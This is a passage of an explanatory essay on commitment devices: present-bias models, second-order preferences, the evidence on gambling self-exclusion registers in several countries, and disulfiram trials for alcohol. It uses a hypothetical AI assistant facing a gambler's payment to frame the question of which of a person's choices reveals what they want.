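# Commitment devices and what they reveal about people's preferences

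## What a commitment device is and what it might reveal

A commitment device is an arrangement a person makes now that removes or penalizes an option they would otherwise have later. People who expect their self-control to fail join registers that bar them from casinos, take a drug that makes them ill if they drink, lock savings away until a fixed date, sign contracts that fine them for smoking, and block distracting websites during working hours. In *An Economic Theory of Self-Control*, Shefrin and Thaler (1978) pointed out that consumers in standard theory can never benefit from restricting their own choices, yet people often do so. Someone who uses a commitment device acts on one wish to defeat another, so anyone inferring their preferences from their behavior has to account for both.

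On the first of the month, a man who gambles most weekends signs up to a national self-exclusion register for six months. Self-exclusion means asking a gambling operator, or a register that many operators must consult, to refuse a person's bets for a set period. On the twentieth he finds an offshore betting site that does not consult the register, opens an account and bets for an evening. This is a breach, which means doing the excluded thing while the commitment is still in force. He registered and bet voluntarily. An observer who knew only about the registration would conclude that he does not want to gamble, but the bet alone would suggest the opposite.

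Economists call a preference inferred from what a person chooses, rather than what they say, a revealed preference. Inferring preferences this way works well as long as the choices agree. Conflicting choices create a practical problem for a value learner, an AI system that infers what people want from their behaviour and other evidence and then acts on the inference. Suppose the man has an AI assistant with access to his bank account, and on the twentieth it must approve or hold up his payment to the offshore site. It has the payment request and a record of the registration.

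### Hard devices, soft devices and motives

A hard commitment blocks an option or costs money to break, while a soft commitment relies on labels, reminders, or guilt and other psychological discomfort. *Commitment Contracts* (Bryan, Karlan and Nelson, 2009), a review of the theory and the early trials, illustrates the difference with two savings accounts. In one, the saver forfeits interest after missing a monthly instalment. The other is a separate account labelled "Hawaiian Vacation". The review treats hardness as a matter of degree, ranging from devices that make an option so expensive that it is effectively unavailable to those that cause a little guilt when broken. The gambler's register is a hard commitment with operators who must consult it, but with other operators the only barrier is the trouble of finding them.

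Bryan and colleagues had hoped to define a commitment device in one line but could not, because whether an arrangement is one depends on the person's purpose as well as its terms. It must make some later choice less attractive. Its main purpose must be to help the person carry out a plan that they themselves, rather than a change in prices, might derail, and it must not be a move against somebody else. Painting one's nails with a treatment against nail-biting counts, but buying pink varnish probably does not. A season ticket to the opera may count if the buyer wants to hold herself to a plan of becoming more cultured, but not if she bought it to keep her husband away from a football game. Buying in bulk could count or not, depending on the reason. One shopper does it to save trips and another to hold himself to a plan, while a third refuses to do it because he would eat the whole box.

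The same doubt applies to the gambler's registration. He may have signed because he feared what he would do on Saturday nights or because his wife had threatened to leave, and the register entry would look the same either way. Bryan and colleagues admit that defining a commitment device by motive is awkward for a discipline that works from observable choices, but they keep the definition.

In his lecture *Ethics, Law, and the Exercise of Self-Command*, the economist Thomas Schelling (1982) describes a traveller who knows he will want to watch the film on television tonight. Ordinarily he makes sure that his hotel room has a set. But the same prediction can lead him to ask for a room without one, and Schelling adds that he would even pay extra to have the set disconnected. The traveller expects the same wish in both cases, but in the second he tries to stop himself from acting on it.

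### Why anyone would pay for fewer options

The idea of a commitment device is at least as old as the *Odyssey*, in which Odysseus has his crew tie him to the mast so that he can hear the Sirens and survive. The economist Alfred Marshall noticed, as George Ainslie recounts in *"Eyes Open" Self Control*, that poor people preferred to buy coal and alcohol in small amounts even when stocking up at home would have been cheaper. In Strotz's theory, set out in *Myopia and Inconsistency in Dynamic Utility Maximization* (1955), anyone who discounts the future at other than a constant rate will later want to abandon their own best plan, and may therefore bar options in advance or arrange a penalty for their future self. Schelling's *The intimate contest for self-command* (1980) described people as behaving like two selves competing for control, and collected the tactics they use, from putting the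 alarm clock across the room to having their jaws wired shut. Thaler and Shefrin (1981), in the published version of their 1978 draft, treated a person as an organisation in which a far-sighted planner tries to manage doers who care only about the present.

Many economists now work with a simpler formula, which Bryan and colleagues trace to Phelps and Pollak (1968) and Laibson (1997). It adds present bias, extra weight on the immediate moment, to ordinary discounting. A person values a course of action at

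value = u₀ + β(δu₁ + δ²u₂ + …)

where u₀ is the pleasure or pain of the present moment, u₁ that of the next day, and so on. The factor δ stands for ordinary discounting at a constant rate. Over a day or two it makes almost no difference, so take it as 1. The factor β (beta) is a number below 1 that multiplies all later costs and benefits alike.

Suppose an evening's gambling gives pleasure of 6 at the time and harm of 10 the next day, and β is 0.5. The day before, both pleasure and harm lie in the future, so β halves both. The evening is worth 0.5 × (6 − 10) = −2, and the person rejects it. At the door, the pleasure is immediate, so β halves only the harm. The evening is now worth 6 − 0.5 × 10 = +1, and they go in. They have learned nothing new and the odds are the same, so their choice changes only because they are evaluating the evening at a different time.

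Economists call people who foresee their own present bias sophisticated. On the day before, a sophisticated person compares an evening out worth −2 with an evening at home worth 0, and would give up as much as 2 units for a block. A naive person does not foresee the bias, and most people are partly naive. Suppose a gambler's β is 0.5 but he expects it to be 0.7. He predicts that at the door the evening will be worth 6 − 0.7 × 10 = −1, so he expects to stay away and gives up nothing for a block.

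With these numbers, the dividing line is a β of 0.6, at which 6 exactly balances the discounted harm. People whose real β is 0.5 all value tomorrow's evening at −2, but they will pay up to 2 for a block if they believe their β is below 0.6 and nothing if they believe it is above. Take-up, the share of people offered a device who accept it, therefore depends on people's beliefs about their β as well as on their preferences. Someone who turns down a block may like gambling, or may dislike it as much as someone who accepts but be overconfident about their self-control.

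The same arithmetic shows how someone can sign a contract and then break it. Say a contract fines the person 1 unit on the day after any gambling. Someone who believes their β is 0.55 expects the fine to be enough, because 6 − 0.55 × 11 = −0.05. When the time comes, their real β of 0.5 gives 6 − 0.5 × 11 = +0.5, so they gamble and owe the fine. A fine above 2 would have stopped them. Bryan and colleagues note that partly naive people will sign contracts too weak to hold them, and that firms can profit by selling them such contracts. Collins, in the online chapter *Commitment*, which has many worked examples of this kind, observes that a large enough stake always succeeds in problems of this form, so the sophisticated person in the model never has to pay it.

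Even less inconvenience is enough to keep the person out if it comes at the moment of gambling. β does not shrink it then, so anything above 1 unit works. If these numbers describe the man on the register, then finding the offshore site and opening an account was less than 1 unit of inconvenience for him.

The share of people who are present-biased is uncertain. Bryan and colleagues describe a study by Ashraf and colleagues, who asked microfinance clients in the Philippines whether they would prefer 200 pesos now or 250 in a month, and then 200 pesos in six months or 250 in seven. Of these clients, 28% were more patient in the second choice than in the first. The questions were hypothetical, but Bauer and colleagues put similar ones to microfinance clients in India with real money and found such reversals in 20%. Bryan and colleagues also discuss Ariel Rubinstein's objection that people may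 simply ignore whichever feature of two options looks alike. Six months and seven months look alike, so people choose by the amount of money, but "now" and "in a month" look different, so the delay still matters. Someone who chooses this way would show the reversal without having any urge they would pay to restrain, so the survey answers alone are weak evidence that a fifth or a quarter of people would want a commitment device.

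### Wrong reasons for accepting a block, and good ones for refusing

Acceptance is ambiguous too, because some of it may come from valuation noise, which is random error in judging what an unfamiliar offer is worth. Suppose a block is nearly free and worth exactly nothing to each of a hundred people, and each of them misjudges its worth by a random amount that is as likely to be too high as too low. About fifty will accept it, even though none of them struggles with temptation.

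People can also be sincerely mistaken about their own weakness. *Learning Self-Control* (Ali 2011) builds on Thaler and Shefrin's planner and doer. In its example, the planner books one of two restaurants each period, one that serves only fish and one that serves fish and steak. Fish is usually the better choice, but steak is better on some evenings, so he would like to have both options if he could trust himself. He can find out whether he resists the steak only by going where it is served. After enough bad evenings he gives up experimenting and books the fish restaurant for good. Ali shows that this can happen even to a planner whose doer resists temptation well enough. A person who overrates his self-control, by contrast, keeps facing temptation and seeing evidence that he is wrong, so the error that lasts is binding oneself too much. Devices that leave some freedom can prevent this error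 because they let the person keep learning. In the gambling example, a man whose β is really 0.7 would stay at home without the exclusion, but he could renew it year after year and never find that out.

Strotz argued that people do not bind themselves more often because they are uncertain about their future tastes and opportunities, and so are willing to give something up to keep their options open. Someone who foresees a temptation may still decline a commitment device because they might later have a good reason to want what it blocks.

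### A preference about the act, or about the desire

A man who correctly predicts that he will gamble, and signs the register to prevent it, may simply want to stay at home tomorrow. That is a first-order preference, meaning a preference between acts or outcomes, and it is unusual only in that he holds it today about a choice he will face later. Or he may wish that gambling did not attract him. That is a second-order preference, meaning a preference about which first-order preferences he has or acts on. Meta-preference is the wider term for any preference about one's own preferences, and second-order preferences are the simplest kind. A man who gambles, feels guilty, and wishes the guilt weighed less with him also has a meta-preference, but his counts against signing the register.

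The philosopher Harry Frankfurt drew this distinction in 1971, as part of an account of what makes somebody a person. According to Pomona College's course notes on his paper, a second-order desire is a desire to have some first-order desire, and a second-order volition is a desire that a particular first-order desire be the one that moves one to act. Frankfurt's example of someone with a second-order desire but no second-order volition is a doctor who wants to feel an addict's craving, so as to understand his patients, but doesn't want to take the drug. Frankfurt is mainly concerned with second-order volitions. His unwilling addict wants not to want the drug but takes it anyway, and might say he does so against his own will. The wanton addict has never considered which of his desires he would like to win. The willing addict has the same craving and is happy to have it.

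Any of the three gamblers might put himself on an exclusion register. The unwilling gambler is the most obvious case. The wanton one might sign up on a morning when he is more worried about the rent than excited about the races, with no opinion about which feeling should prevail. The willing gambler, who enjoys being a gambling man, might exclude himself for the spring to save up for a week in Las Vegas. The β sum fits all three, since it includes only the values, −2 on one day and +1 on the next, and not the gambler's attitude to them. Some economists hold that no second-order preference is needed to explain why people choose blocks.

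Offering a pill that permanently ended the urge to bet would help to distinguish the man saving for Las Vegas from the unwilling gambler. The first would refuse it, and the second would probably take it. The evidence would still be imperfect, because somebody with no view about his own desires might take the pill just to avoid the effort of resisting. A register changes a person's options but not his desire, so signing it is better evidence of his attitude to betting than of his attitude to the urge to bet.

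### Which choice to serve

In the 1982 lecture, Schelling asked how people who have promised to restrain a friend should decide "which side we are on" when the friend later asks to be released. He thought the familiar cases were mostly easy. If a man asks us while sober to keep his car keys, we feel bound by that request and discount what he says when he is drunk at midnight. Schelling found other cases harder, such as that of a daughter who starves herself to be thin. There, the mother worries about her daughter's earlier, more resolute self.

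A preference is not better just because it came first. Shefrin and Thaler's draft describes a man who, at three in the afternoon, prefers fish for dinner but knows he will prefer meat by dinner time. If he shops at three, he has reason to buy the fish only if he judges that his afternoon preference is in some sense the right one. In another of their cases, he always orders too much in restaurants because he is hungry and can smell the kitchen. He would order the right amount by telephone in the afternoon, and he clearly has reason to do so because he recognises the hunger and the smells as a bias.

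Bryan and colleagues give the example of Rachel, a runner who, before a ten-mile training run, promises a friend $1,000 if she walks any of it. Whether the contract does her good depends on whether she is better informed about the costs and benefits of running before the run or during it. Beforehand she may not remember how much running hurts, while during the run she feels exactly how much it does. Similarly, the gambler knows how much he enjoys betting when he is at the betting site, but he may have had a clearer view of his bank balance on the morning of the first. Bryan and colleagues conclude that the two choices alone cannot show when a person is better informed, and they favour adding other evidence, such as psychological data.

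The assistant with access to the man's bank account may have little of that. It has his registration from the first and his payment request from the twentieth. Which should it act on?

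## Self-exclusion from gambling

The gambler signed up for six months, the shortest term that Britain's national register for online gambling offers, according to Gamstop (2026), the organisation that runs it. On the Czech register he would have had to stay for at least a year, and in Australia he could have barred himself for life. Such rules affect what we can learn about what he wants, because people stay on some registers by doing nothing but must sign up again to stay on others.

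### From one site's list to a national register

The simplest exclusion covers a single operator. *Self-Exclusion among Online Poker Gamblers* (Luquiens, Dugravot and colleagues, 2019) describes how it works at Winamax, a French poker site. A player chooses a period of up to three years, during which he cannot use his account and the company sends him no offers. He can still open an account with a competitor. When the period ends, the company emails him, and he can play again without any further step. Britain's scheme for betting shops is slightly broader. According to Retail Times, people use it to bar themselves from several named premises around their home and workplace for up to 18 months.

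A national register lets a person exclude themselves from every licensed operator it covers with one application. Sweden opened its register, Spelpaus ("gambling break"), in January 2019. The gambling regulator, Spelinspektionen, runs it, and licensed companies must check it every time a customer logs in. *Self-exclusion and breaching of self-exclusion from gambling* (Håkansson and Komzia, 2023) lists terms of one, three, six and twelve months, and a person who wants longer has to sign up again. *Gambling Despite Nationwide Self-Exclusion* (Håkansson and Widinghoff, 2020) instead describes the longest option as open-ended, with a right to leave after twelve months.

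Australia's self-exclusion register, BetStop, opened in August 2023 and applies to about 180 online and telephone betting companies, according to the Australian Communications and Media Authority (ACMA 2025). Exclusions last from three months to a lifetime (Eccles 2025, *Report of the Statutory Review of BetStop*). Registrants can name a support person, whom the register notifies when the exclusion is about to end. Some registrants cancel early, so the chosen term is not fully binding.

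The Czech finance ministry has kept a register of people excluded from gambling since 2020. ČT24 (2026), the Czech public broadcaster's news channel, reports that people who sign up voluntarily can apply to leave after a year at the earliest, and that anyone who does not apply stays on the list.

Most British banks offer a smaller device, a gambling block, which Gamstop recommends using alongside its own. Once the customer switches it on in the banking app, the bank declines card payments to merchants whose category code marks them as gambling businesses. He can switch it off whenever he likes, but most banks wait 48 or 72 hours before allowing gambling payments again. For someone with present bias, that wait could provide most of the protection. The evening's gambling that was worth +1 to him at the door is worth −2 when it is two days off, so he has no reason to lift the block. A man without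 present bias who thinks the evening worthwhile will lift it, wait and then bet.

Enrolment is large and mostly growing. Gamstop had 614,738 people on its online register in July 2026, up from about 562,000 at the end of 2025. The regulator Spelinspektionen's annual report, *Årsredovisning 2025*, gives 134,484 for Spelpaus. That number was just under 138,000 at the end of June 2026, after falling 0.7% over the quarter, according to SoloAzar (2026), a trade site reporting the regulator's figures. ACMA's *BetStop* (2026) lists 65,430 total registrations by 30 June 2026, of which 40,160 were still active. The Czech register had more than 64,000 people who had signed up voluntarily early in 2026, over twice as many as at the end of 2024.

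### Where the block leaks

A national self-exclusion register such as Sweden's Spelpaus binds only the operators that have to check it. The Swedish regulator's study of gambling outside the licence system, *Kanaliseringsgrad på den svenska spelmarknaden 2025* (Spelinspektionen, 2026), lists 2,186 unlicensed websites found by the end of April 2026. The regulator estimates that companies without a Swedish licence took about 16% of the money in the competitive part of the market in 2025. It also asked people whose latest bet had been with an unlicensed operator why they had gone there. The most common answer was no particular reason (23%), and the most common specific reason was being shut out through Spelpaus (13%). Only 53 people answered, so the 13% is about seven people.

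In a report to the government on Spelpaus, Spelinspektionen also discusses a rule against payment companies passing money from people on the register to unlicensed operators. The AI assistant in the example, which has to decide whether to approve or hold up such a payment, would be doing the same job for one customer.

Licensed companies also let some excluded people bet. Eccles heard that exclusion often fails because the personal details someone gave to BetStop do not match those on the betting account. Asking for more details at registration would prevent some of these failures, but he wants registration to stay quick because many people register at a vulnerable moment and need help at once. Nobody knows how common the failures are. BetStop users told him that they knew ways round the block, yet few formal complaints mention this. Some failures are the companies' fault. The Straight (2026)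 reports that ACMA found six licensed bookmakers had broken the BetStop rules and fined one of them, Tabcorp, $112,680.

Other gaps are deliberate. Spelpaus does not cover bingo halls, lottery tickets sold in grocery shops, or the small-stakes casino tables in Swedish restaurants. BetStop does not cover any in-person betting or online keno, a rapid lottery game on which some sites let a customer spend up to $1,000 every three minutes. Eccles recommends adding keno to BetStop.

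At a casino or betting shop, self-exclusion depends on staff checking who comes in. *Gambling Harm-Minimisation Tools and Their Impact on Gambling Behaviour* (Riley, Oakes and Lawn, 2024) reviews 55 studies, including several on such venues. Hayer and colleagues analysed administrative records of exclusions and found inspection so poor that barred players could still gamble. They suggested that a venue's interest in taking bets conflicts with its duty to refuse them. Pickering and colleagues studied people on a scheme that barred them from many venues at once for up to 24 months. About a third gambled at a venue they had barred themselves from. People who complied did so mainly because they feared embarrassment if staff recognised them. The scheme is formally a hard commitment, but for these people it worked largely as a soft one. Håkansson and Komzia suspect that online exclusion lacks this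 protection, because a person can sign up, relapse and find a new site in complete secrecy on a phone.

### Signing up

Most people who exclude themselves from gambling show signs of a gambling problem. In May 2022 Håkansson and Komzia surveyed 1,505 Swedes who had gambled in the past year, and 135 of them (9%) had used Spelpaus, Sweden's national self-exclusion register, since 2019. On a standard questionnaire, 80% of these 135 scored as moderate-risk or problem gamblers, compared with 21% of the other respondents. This supports the view that people who exclude themselves don't want to gamble the way they do.

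It does not fit everyone, though. One in five of the Swedish self-excluders scored as having little or no gambling problem. Riley and colleagues also describe a study by Catania and Griffiths of customers who excluded themselves from an online platform. A fifth had gambled online for less than 24 hours, and half had held their account for less than a week. Some may have gambled for a long time elsewhere, but the others had hardly begun to find out how well they resist temptation. Ali's planner, by contrast, gives up on the steak restaurant only after enough bad evenings.

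The length of exclusion people choose is also some evidence of their preferences. More than half of those on Gamstop's register chose the maximum of five years. In Australia, 25,155 registrants (38%) chose a lifetime and 11,784 (18%) chose the minimum of three months. If people refuse to bind themselves because they want to keep their options open, as Strotz thought, then someone who signs up for life is either very sure of themselves or not thinking about their later wishes at all when they sign up.

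Figures from Croatia suggest that some belong to the unthinking group. The country's register opened in August 2025 and had 9,615 people on it by 25 May 2026, according to Dnevnik.hr's *Velik broj Hrvata zatražio da im se zabrani kockanje*. Nearly 90% of the requests were for permanent exclusion, so roughly a thousand were not, yet 1,536 people had already applied for removal. If each person is counted only once, several hundred must have asked for a permanent ban and then, within ten months, asked to come off the list.

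During the 2026 World Cup, Gamstop registrations fell while England were playing and rose afterwards, with spikes on the next working day. Someone who signs up the morning after losing a bet may be acting as the planner in Thaler and Shefrin's model, or may be acting on another passing feeling.

Not signing up is even weaker evidence of a person's preferences. Eccles cites research in which only 33.5% of Australians who had bet in the past year had heard of BetStop, so about two thirds could not have decided against joining.

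### The panic button

Since July 2024, Czech law has required gambling operators to provide a "panic button" that blocks a player's access for two days. More than 100,000 people have used it, nearly half of them repeatedly, according to ČT24. In early 2026, 92% of users pressed it online, where it has to be visible and quick to reach. Viktor Mravčík, an addiction specialist at Charles University in Prague, told the channel that the button helps gamblers use their impulsiveness, which otherwise works against them, to their advantage. It also gives them time to look for help or to exclude themselves for longer.

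A player may press the button in the middle of an evening's play, even though gambling at that moment is worth +1 in the β calculation, because the block also covers the following day. He loses 1 by giving up tonight. If he knows that he would gamble again tomorrow, preventing that is worth 2 to him, because tomorrow's evening is worth −2 as seen from today. He therefore gains 1 overall from a two-day block, but would lose from a block for tonight alone. When the block ends, he faces the same calculation and may press again.

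Repeated self-exclusion could also come from passing regret. A player who presses the button after every bad loss, but feels differently by the weekend, also becomes a repeat user. Any repeat user must have gone back to gambling between presses, so repeated use is evidence that he keeps wanting to stop and keeps wanting to play. It cannot show which of these wishes he would endorse on reflection.

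### Gambling while excluded

*A Systematic Review of Land-Based Self-Exclusion Programs* (Kotter, Kräplin and colleagues, 2018) covers 19 studies of schemes at physical venues. Between 8% and 59% of participants breached their exclusion, and between 13% and 81% stopped gambling altogether. The studies agreed more closely about severity. Between 61% and 95% of participants were pathological gamblers before exclusion, compared with 13% to 26% afterwards. However, participants in all 19 studies had chosen to enrol, and none were assigned at random. People who sign up when their gambling is at its worst would often have improved somewhat without excluding themselves, so the fall overstates the effect of exclusion.

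The Swedish figures come from online gamblers, for whom an offshore site is only a search away:

| Sample | Had used Spelpaus | Gambled during the exclusion |
|---|---|---|
| 997 people who had gambled online at least ten times in the past year, May 2020 | 65 | 38% |
| 1,505 people who had gambled at least once in the past year, May 2022 | 135 | 49% |
| 74 patients at a gambling clinic, January to September 2021 | 60 | 68% |

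Håkansson and Widinghoff ran the 2020 survey, and Håkansson and Komzia ran the 2022 one. The clinic figures are from *Multi-operator Self-exclusion as a Harm Reduction Measure in Problem Gambling*, for which Håkansson and Åkesson (2022) reviewed patient records at the unit in southern Sweden where both worked. Of the 41 patients who had gambled despite Spelpaus, 28 used unlicensed websites, and another nine played under somebody else's identity or at unlicensed venues.

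All three samples leave out some of the people for whom exclusion worked. Both surveys recruited only people who had gambled in the past year, so anyone who joined Spelpaus more than a year before the survey and never bet again could not take part. The clinic saw only people who still needed treatment. The breach rate among everyone who has used Spelpaus is therefore probably lower than these figures.

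The surveys also counted some gambling that Spelpaus never prohibited. In 2022, 65 people reported gambling during their exclusion. Of these, 21 mentioned lotteries and 12 mentioned restaurant casinos, but the register does not cover restaurant casinos or lottery tickets bought in shops. Online casinos were still the most common answer, from 40 people. The paper gives this as 82%, which would be right if 49 people had breached their exclusion, but 40 out of 65 is 62%. Most of the 40 presumably used unlicensed sites, since every licensed online casino must turn away people on the register.

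Of those who gambled during their exclusion, 89% were moderate-risk or problem gamblers, compared with 69% of those who kept to it. People who breached also reported more mental health problems. They are the people whom gambling harms most, though the trouble they took to gamble could suggest that they want to gamble more than the others do. A strong urge makes a breach likely whether or not the person welcomes the urge, so both Frankfurt's willing addict and his unwilling one would gamble on offshore sites.

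### What happens to gambling after an exclusion

Surveys of users tend to be encouraging. ACMA commissioned one and concluded that self-exclusion improves people's quality of life, but only 381 of the 12,876 people invited took part (SBC News, *ACMA hopeful self-exclusion figures will support BetStop review*, 2025). People whom BetStop had helped may have been more likely to respond.

Luquiens and colleagues had better data, because Winamax gave them its account records. They compared all 4,887 players who first excluded themselves from the site between June 2010 and October 2016 with 4,451 players of the same sex, age and length of membership who had never excluded themselves. For each group, they compared play in the four weeks before exclusion with play up to a year after it ended.

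| Average over four weeks | Before exclusion | A year after it ended |
|---|---|---|
| Money lost, self-excluders | €398.50 | €32.30 |
| Money lost, comparison group | €12.90 | €4.20 |
| Time played, self-excluders | 32.8 hours | 6.3 hours |
| Time played, comparison group | 3.5 hours | 1.3 hours |

Self-excluders from a poker site cut their losses by 92% and their playing time by 81%, but a comparison group that had not self-excluded also cut its losses by 67% and its time by 63%. Many people gradually stop playing on their own. The researchers also could not match players on how heavily they gambled, so the self-excluders started out losing about thirty times as much as the comparison group.

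To make the comparison fairer, the researchers looked separately at players who had lost more than €170 in the four weeks and at players who had spent more than 23 hours at the tables. Among the players with the most hours, self-excluders reduced their hours by more than the comparison group did, and the difference was clear but small (0.34 standard deviations). Among the heavy losers, both self-excluders and the comparison group lost less than before, but the study did not establish that self-exclusion made the fall any larger. The estimated difference was 0.18 standard deviations and was not statistically significant (p = 0.072, where researchers usually require less than 0.05).

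That result is weaker than it sounds, because the comparison group had only 79 heavy losers, against more than 2,200 people who had excluded themselves. The study could easily have missed a modest effect on money. The researchers also could not see what anyone bet on other sites. They suggest that players who stay off the exclusion list may be confident that they can cut down unaided, while those who sign up may lack that confidence. Beliefs about β played the same role in the earlier calculations.

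A randomised trial assigns exclusion by chance, which avoids the problem of who chooses to enrol. Caillon and colleagues recruited at-risk and problem online gamblers, but not pathological gamblers, and assigned some of them to a seven-day exclusion that they could not shorten. Luquiens and colleagues report that two months later, changes in spending and playing time did not differ significantly between the excluded group and the control group. Riley and colleagues add that the excluded group had fewer cravings and fewer distorted beliefs about gambling.

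In the trial, a week's enforced break did not change how people later gambled, though it temporarily weakened their desire to. A register directly changes only a person's options, but if the craving fades while gambling is out of reach, people who wish they weren't drawn to gambling also have a reason to sign up. A seven-day break is weak evidence about a five-year exclusion, and the trial left out the people with the most severe problems. French data on short exclusions are consistent with the trial's result, since terms of under three months showed no significant effect on the heaviest players, but the comparison groups there were also tiny, at 18 and 35 people.

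### Staying on the list

People who stay on a self-exclusion register after the minimum term ends might seem to be confirming their original decision. The Czech finance ministry presents its figures this way. A spokeswoman told ČT24 that about 8% of volunteers have had their names removed and the other 92% have stayed, even after the one-year minimum.

But many of the 92% had not yet been on the register for a year. ČT24 does not say how many had, though its figures allow an estimate. If 64,000 is more than double the number at the end of 2024, fewer than 32,000 volunteers were on the list then. About 2,300 join each month, so at most about 37,000 could have completed a year by the start of March 2026. Eight per cent of 64,000 is about 5,100, which is 14% of 37,000. At least about one in seven of those who were free to leave had therefore done so, and some of the others had been free to leave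 for only a few weeks.

Even with this correction, most stayed. But people remain on the Czech register unless they ask to leave. Some of those who remain still want the block. Others may have lost interest in gambling, forgotten about the register or found an unlicensed site that does not check it. Treating everyone who remains as having made a fresh choice to be blocked would therefore include many people who stayed through inertia.

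When a self-exclusion term expires automatically, inertia favors a return to gambling. More than two thirds of the online poker players in an earlier study by Luquiens and colleagues went back to gambling after their first exclusion, according to Riley and colleagues. The operator encourages this by emailing players when the term ends and sometimes offering them incentives to return. Most of those who returned later excluded themselves again, after a period of heavier gambling than the one before their first exclusion. The second exclusion makes their return weaker evidence that they had wanted to gamble all along.

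Since the end of 2024, people who choose a five-year exclusion on the self-exclusion register Gamstop have been able to have it renew automatically. SBC News' *Gamstop data suggests youth more conscious about gambling* (2026) reports that by the end of 2025 more than half of those taking the five-year term chose this option. They are binding themselves against a decision they would otherwise face five years later. This is hard to explain as passing regret, although ticking a box takes very little effort. Whether a register should hold someone who has changed his mind is a moral question. A term without an exit also makes changes of mind harder to observe, because people can only register them by breaching the exclusion.

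### Who is doing the binding

In July 2024 the Czech Republic began to let people enrol through gambling operators. Since then 46,960 people have voluntarily done so, compared with 17,388 who used the ministry's own form, the post or an office. Mravčík credits the simpler procedure with part of the growth in numbers. Czech gamblers did not become twice as keen to stop in little more than a year, so the rise is due more to enrolling becoming easier than to a change in what people want.

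Family members' influence on self-exclusion seldom appears in the records. Only about one in ten active BetStop users has named a support person, which Eccles links to the shame that keeps people from telling even close relatives about their gambling. Among current users, 70% of those with a support person chose a lifetime exclusion, compared with 56% of those without. People who cancelled early were less likely to have named anyone. Supporters may help people keep to the plan, or the most determined people may be more likely to ask for a supporter. Some people may have enrolled for a spouse's sake and let the spouse monitor them.

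In some places relatives can apply to have a gambler excluded. Macau received 952 requests for exclusion from its casinos in 2025, and 124 of them came from third parties, including family members, according to Macau Daily Times' *Casino self-exclusion requests hit record high in 2025* (2026). Ukraine's register had more than 16,000 people on it by the end of April 2026. People there can exclude themselves for between six months and three years, according to Delo.ua's *У 2026 році різко зросла кількість заяв про самообмеження від азартних ігор* (2026). A close relative can have a gambler excluded for up to six months and then ask for an extension. In Singapore, which has a similar scheme, relatives told researchers they had applied because of the financial and other harm they were suffering. Those who thought it had worked described relief and better family finances.

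Governments and casinos also exclude people who haven't asked to be excluded. The Czech list held 235,471 names on 1 March 2026, but only about 64,000 were volunteers. The ministry had added the rest, nearly three quarters of the total. Swiss casinos must bar customers whom they believe to be gambling beyond their means, and the ban applies in every casino in the country. These involuntary exclusions are not commitment devices, because the people bound by them did not choose them. A name on an exclusion list therefore doesn't by itself show that the person chose to be excluded.

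Exclusions imposed by others seem to work about as well as voluntary ones. Riley and colleagues describe a study by Lischer and Schwarz in which people barred from casinos by others had gambled more beforehand than people who had excluded themselves, but did not reduce their gambling by more. Many participants kept gambling during their exclusion by visiting casinos in neighbouring jurisdictions. Another study followed people for eight years after their exclusion and found similar reductions in both groups. Neither study assigned people at random, but if the finding is right, gambling less after joining a register does not show that a person wanted to join it.

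Official figures can also count an exclusion as voluntary when family pressure prompted it. In Macau or Ukraine, for example, a gambler who knows that his father is about to request his exclusion can apply first and choose his own term.

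## Disulfiram and paid sobriety for alcohol

Gambling operators can refuse bets from people who have excluded themselves, but a drinker can't count on sellers to refuse her, because almost every supermarket sells alcohol. She can instead take disulfiram, which makes people ill if they drink, or make some of her money depend on staying sober. Many rickshaw drivers in an Indian field experiment chose the second option, even when it was certain to reduce their pay.

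### How a morning pill binds the evening

The body turns alcohol into acetaldehyde, which is toxic, and then breaks down the acetaldehyde with an enzyme called aldehyde dehydrogenase. Disulfiram blocks this enzyme. If someone drinks while the drug is active, acetaldehyde builds up, and they usually flush, feel their heart race, and become nauseous or vomit. Schallenberg, Vogel‐Blaschka and colleagues (2025), in *Effectiveness of Disulfiram as Adjunct to Addiction‐Focused Treatment*, also list irregular heartbeat and loss of consciousness. They call deaths exceptional, though Kondratavičiūtė, Banionis and colleagues (2025), in *Sudden Unexpected Death and Alcohol Addiction*, describe a sudden death in connection with the drug.

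Disulfiram's effect lasts for days after a dose, so Schallenberg and colleagues' clinic in Dresden can give the drug three times a week instead of daily. A pill taken at breakfast still deters drinking that evening.

Suppose an evening's drinking has the same values as the evening's gambling in the earlier example. At breakfast it is worth −2 to the drinker, so she has a reason to take the pill. By evening, drinking would be worth +1 to her if she hadn't taken it. If she has, drinking makes her ill that same evening, so any illness worse than 1 unit is enough to stop her. A hangover may feel just as bad, but it comes the next morning, so she discounts it by half.

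If the threat of a reaction to alcohol works, the patient never has one. Brewer and Streel (2025), in *Disulfiram Treatment for Alcohol Abuse*, a letter responding to the Dresden study, argue that doctors should therefore call disulfiram a deterrent rather than "aversive". They compare it to a speed camera, which slows down drivers who have never been fined. Brewer and Streel have promoted the drug for decades, but they have a point about how it works, since most patients in most studies never risk a drink while taking it.

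### Why blinded trials find no effect

In a blinded drug trial, patients do not know whether they are taking the drug or a placebo, so both groups have the same expectations and any difference between them must come from the drug's chemistry. But disulfiram works by making patients expect to get sick if they drink. Someone on the placebo who thinks a glass of wine might make her vomit has the same reason to refuse it as someone on the real drug. Both groups may drink much less than they otherwise would, and the trial would still show no difference between them. Patients can also find out which group they are in by taking a small drink, and those on the placebo then know they can keep drinking without getting sick.

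Skinner, Lahmek and colleagues (2014), in *Disulfiram Efficacy in the Treatment of Alcohol Dependence*, tested this explanation by pooling 22 randomised trials that included 2,414 patients, nearly nine in ten of them men. They compared blinded trials with open-label ones, in which patients know what they are taking. They measured the effect in standard deviations, where 0.2 counts as small, 0.5 as medium and 0.8 as large.

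| Trials | Advantage of disulfiram | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| All 22 | 0.58 | 0.35 to 0.82 |
| Blinded | 0.01 | −0.29 to 0.32 |
| Open-label | 0.70 | 0.46 to 0.93 |
| Open-label, someone watched patients take the drug | 0.82 | 0.59 to 1.05 |
| Open-label, nobody watched | 0.26 | −0.02 to 0.53 |

Disulfiram had no measurable advantage in blinded trials and a fairly large one in open-label trials, as Skinner and colleagues had predicted. But a useless drug could produce the same pattern, because patients who know they are being treated may try harder, or may under-report their drinking to staff who hope the treatment is working. Comparing blinded and open-label trials cannot separate these effects from a real fear of becoming ill.

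The largest trial in the analysis was designed to separate the drug's chemical effect from the effect of the threat. Fuller and colleagues (1986) followed 605 men at US Veterans Administration hospitals for a year. One group took a normal daily dose of 250 mg. A second group also knew they were taking disulfiram, but got only 1 mg, too little to have any effect. The third group took riboflavin, a vitamin, and knew they were not taking disulfiram. If the threat keeps people sober, the first two groups should do equally well and both should do better than the third.

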